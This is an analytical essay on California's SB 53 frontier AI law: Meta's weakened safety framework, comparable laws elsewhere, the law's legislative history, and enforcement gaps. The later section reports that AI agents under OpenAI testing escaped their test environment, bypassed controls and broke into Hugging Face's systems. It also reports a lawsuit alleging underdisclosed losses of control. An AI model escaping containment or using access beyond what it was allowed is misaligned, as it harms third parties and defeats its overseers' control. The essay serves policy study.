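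The April revision was clearly material, since it changed the main test for dangerous models and the response to the most dangerous ones. Meta therefore had to publish a justification by early May. In the 2026 Framework, Meta promises to publish a justification with each update, "as recorded in the change log". But the log only lists changes. One entry records that the response at the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", but doesn't explain why Meta no longer thought it necessary to stop.

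Meta's launch-day post comes closer to a justification. It argues that advanced models need an approach to safety that scales with the technology, and that greater autonomy calls for tests of whether controls work. This is a fair reason for adding loss of control, but not for loosening the response to a critical model, which the post doesn't mention. Meta could reply that the law requires only "a justification for that modification", so one general reason covers the whole revision. The wording permits this, but a justification that omits the most controversial change is of little use to a reader.

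The log also omits the change to the "net new" baseline, among other changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments from one version of a safety framework to the next and checked whether the company's own account identified each material change. Zhu counted 81 material changes in Meta's revision. Meta's account identified 27 of them, partly identified 20 and left out 34.

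In these changes, Meta added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened or removed 11, by Zhu's count. Weakened or removed commitments therefore made up 46% of Meta's changes to existing commitments, compared with 75% across twelve revisions by seven companies. But Meta's account of the changes left out 42% of them entirely, compared with 30% for all the revisions that came with an account.

These counts depend on judgment. AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. In a check on a sample, the coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly. They agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the account mentioned the change at all, so the figure of 34 omissions is more reliable than the split between fully and partly announced changes.

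Zhu argues that SB 53 requires the wrong thing. The law requires a company to justify changes to its framework, but the public first needs to know what changed, and a company can write a good justification without listing the promises it weakened. The best remedy would be to require both a justification and a list of changes. Companies could provide the list with almost no effort by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text, as Anthropic already does for most revisions of its voluntary policy.

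### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Three other jurisdictions have similar rules. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois passed Senate Bill 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these two laws and SB 53 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and companies can sign a Code of Practice, which requires a "Safety and Security Framework", to show that they comply.

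| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required document | Frontier AI framework | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety and Security Framework |
| Who needs one | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk |
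| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Annual independent audit from 2028 | The European Commission can evaluate models |

New York's law changed a great deal before it was enacted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill awaiting the governor's signature in autumn 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which SB 53 does not do. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists Meta among the bill's opponents, through industry groups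 it is affiliated with.

The New York law that takes effect in January 2027 is much closer to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports a revenue threshold of $500 million and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators have therefore mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, which makes compliance easier for companies that already have a framework.

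Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California requires developers only to describe how they use third parties. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies, including Meta, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

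However, an auditor can confirm very little if a company's promises are vague, such as a promise to consult outside experts where appropriate. Zhu adds that an auditor who reads only the current text will accept every unannounced weakening as the new standard.

The EU's system covers more models and has much larger penalties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signatories of the Code have to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. They also have to include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. This is more than SB 53 requires, though a changelog of a few general lines might be enough.

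Although the Code is voluntary, providers must comply with the AI Act. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, which is 3,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

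A company could probably use one document in both places. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines requirements from the Code with common features of the companies' voluntary policies. Meta's 2026 Framework also has elements of both. It shares phrases with SB 53 and provides for a reassessment at least every twelve months, or sooner if Meta has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it.

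## Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate the most advanced AI models. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in August 2024. Myrow (2024) explained in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that SB 1047 would have required companies to test large models for dangers to people. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

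Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have distinguished between high-risk and harmless uses, and he wanted more evidence about where the technology was heading. He asked a group of experts to provide that evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

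The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. Companies would disclose how they manage risks, and outside evaluators, incident reports and whistleblowers would help the public check those disclosures. SB 53 was a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing power until 9 July, when Wiener expanded it to follow this approach. In his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he described the new duties as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed the final version exactly a year after his veto.

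His complaint about size also applies to SB 53, which covers only models above a computing threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. But the threshold does less harm in a disclosure law, because the state isn't declaring any model safe.

### What the bill lost on the way

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required document | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
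| Size threshold for developers | Over $100 million spent on training a model | Over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Updating the definitions | State regulations | Regulations by the Attorney General | Recommendations to the legislature |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |

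In July, Wiener was still using SB 1047's term for the document, "safety and security protocol". Before the final vote in September, it was replaced by "frontier AI framework", a phrase already in general use. The change mattered little. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* still explains a frontier AI framework as "a safety and security protocol to mitigate catastrophic risks".

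The other changes mattered more. Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Under the higher revenue threshold, a company with $300 million in revenue can train a frontier model without writing a framework, although its model is no less dangerous than a richer company's. Without the Attorney General's power to make rules, outdated definitions are harder to fix.

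The audits were the bill's main tool for verification, but losing them matters less for now because the first would not have come until 2030.

The legislature also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, as Winshell (2025) described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The July version covered employees and contractors, but the final version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that the company is ignoring its framework may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

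### Why make the promise binding?

The argument for SB 53 starts from the fact that AI companies know more about their models than any regulator. They can test a model months before anyone outside sees it, and they employ many of the people who know how to do it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, describes an "evidence dilemma": a state that writes detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A state can act before it knows the right rules if it lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them.

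But the people who know most about a danger may also have the most to lose by disclosing it. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone to check them systematically. Ziosi and colleagues concede that California needs more capacity for evaluation, and they are hardly hostile to the law. One of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the state's expert group and now works at Anthropic. Another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports the law requires.

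Supporters also argue that anyone can compare a published promise with what a company does. For example, in February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul commitments, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. It said the framework required safeguards at that risk level against a model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

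OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

A nonprofit could make the accusation only because the framework was public, which counts in favor of the law. But publication didn't prevent the company from interpreting its own ambiguous sentence after the release, with an explanation that depended on its own tests for autonomy. A court could reject such a reading, but only if the Attorney General brought a case.

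The most serious objection may be that the law encourages companies to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises to stop training if a model passes a certain test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass the test and both companies keep training, only the first has broken the law. A lawyer would therefore advise the first company to make its promise less specific.

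Meta's softer response to critical models in April 2026 fits this pattern, but there is no evidence that SB 53 caused it, and Meta made other parts of its document more specific in the same revision. Companies also have reasons to be specific, such as winning over customers, employees and the groups that grade frameworks, but these reasons existed before the law, while the legal risk is new. The state could address this by specifying how detailed a framework has to be, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the choices California still has to make.

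Another argument for a legal duty is that it stops companies from quietly dropping their promises. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, warning that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programs. The record of the Seoul commitments supports it, since several companies never published the document they had promised and faced no obvious consequences. Under SB 53, a company that qualifies as a large frontier developer must publish one. It can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification, which makes the change more visible.

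The fine, at most $1 million, is unlikely to prevent it either. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in about 17 hours, and Meta, with 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, does so in less than three minutes. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, but that would require the Attorney General to bring a case.

Companies complained that each state might write its own rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged California not to duplicate or contradict other governments' requirements, and noted that it had already decided to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The worry was reasonable, but the state laws that followed have been quite similar. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, and lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent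 federal incident reporting.

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 more broadly, as a "critical first step" that should produce evidence for later policy and so doesn't need to solve every problem itself. This is the best reply to complaints about the law's small fines and missing standards. But it depends on the quality of the evidence, and the first big test of the law's incident reporting went badly.

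### The escape that didn't count

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). But the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

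*SB 53* defines four kinds of critical safety incident. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the July intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury | No: no reported injuries |
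| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No: no reported harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

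The last kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. It also applies only if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" outside a test designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, but bypassing a control isn't necessarily deception.

The exception for tests is a weaker excuse. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which is designed to measure hacking ability, not whether a model will deceive its developer. It is also hard to say whether the intrusion showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, because the law provides no way to measure the increase. Agents that can break into an outside company without being told to could plausibly do much more damage elsewhere. The law's wording is flawed because it makes the state's conclusion defensible.

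SB 1047 would probably have done better here. It defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. A model acting autonomously without a user's request could count, as could a critical failure of technical controls. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

The narrow definition weakens SB 53 as a source of evidence. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than crashes and reveal the same faults. SB 53 mostly requires companies to report the equivalent of crashes. Companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, but these predictions are a poor substitute for reports of actual failures.

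OpenAI seems to have accepted that the law was too weak. In August it said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its precautions.

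Some of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its framework and forbids misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the published framework. The state would also have had to connect a break-in with no reported casualties to the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The older laws also allow more remedies than SB 53, whose enforcement section provides only for fines. Under the older laws, the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Fines under those laws are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled, which could make that number easier to reach.

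According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If the complaint is accurate, the state learned the number of incidents from an investigation rather than from the reporting system it had set up a year earlier.

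OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). No court has decided the case yet.

California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In December Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Monitoring may have made companies more careful, but there is no public evidence either way.

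### Federal preemption and the next bills

The federal government could make much of this irrelevant by overriding, or "preempting", state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from President Trump's budget bill. That September the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its authority to override state laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes a letter in which Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected.

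Trump also signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. Barmann reported that a comprehensive federal AI bill was still before Congress in November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

California has meanwhile started on stricter rules. Senator Josh Becker, whose office posted an announcement dated 4 December 2026, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. Bonta is a sponsor. The bill is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Focal News reported its main terms:

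- The leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they spend on safety and how much on improving capabilities.
- Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- The state would cap the share of computing power that a company can devote to recursive self-improvement.
- A company would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

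The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every three months. Becker said that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of the evaluations was still undecided. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a wider package that would also set safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and impose a moratorium on self-improving AI.

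Becker's bill would restore the independent checks that SB 53 lost in 2025, and make them monthly. It would also limit what a company may do regardless of what its framework says, which SB 53 deliberately avoids. A company could not get around a numerical cap by making a vague promise, though it could still argue with the state about which computing work counts as self-improvement. Quarterly reviews would address the worry that fixed rules go out of date, but an emergency services office would have the difficult job of judging research plans at the world's most advanced AI labs. The bill may also change considerably, as both of Wiener's bills did, and it may never become law.
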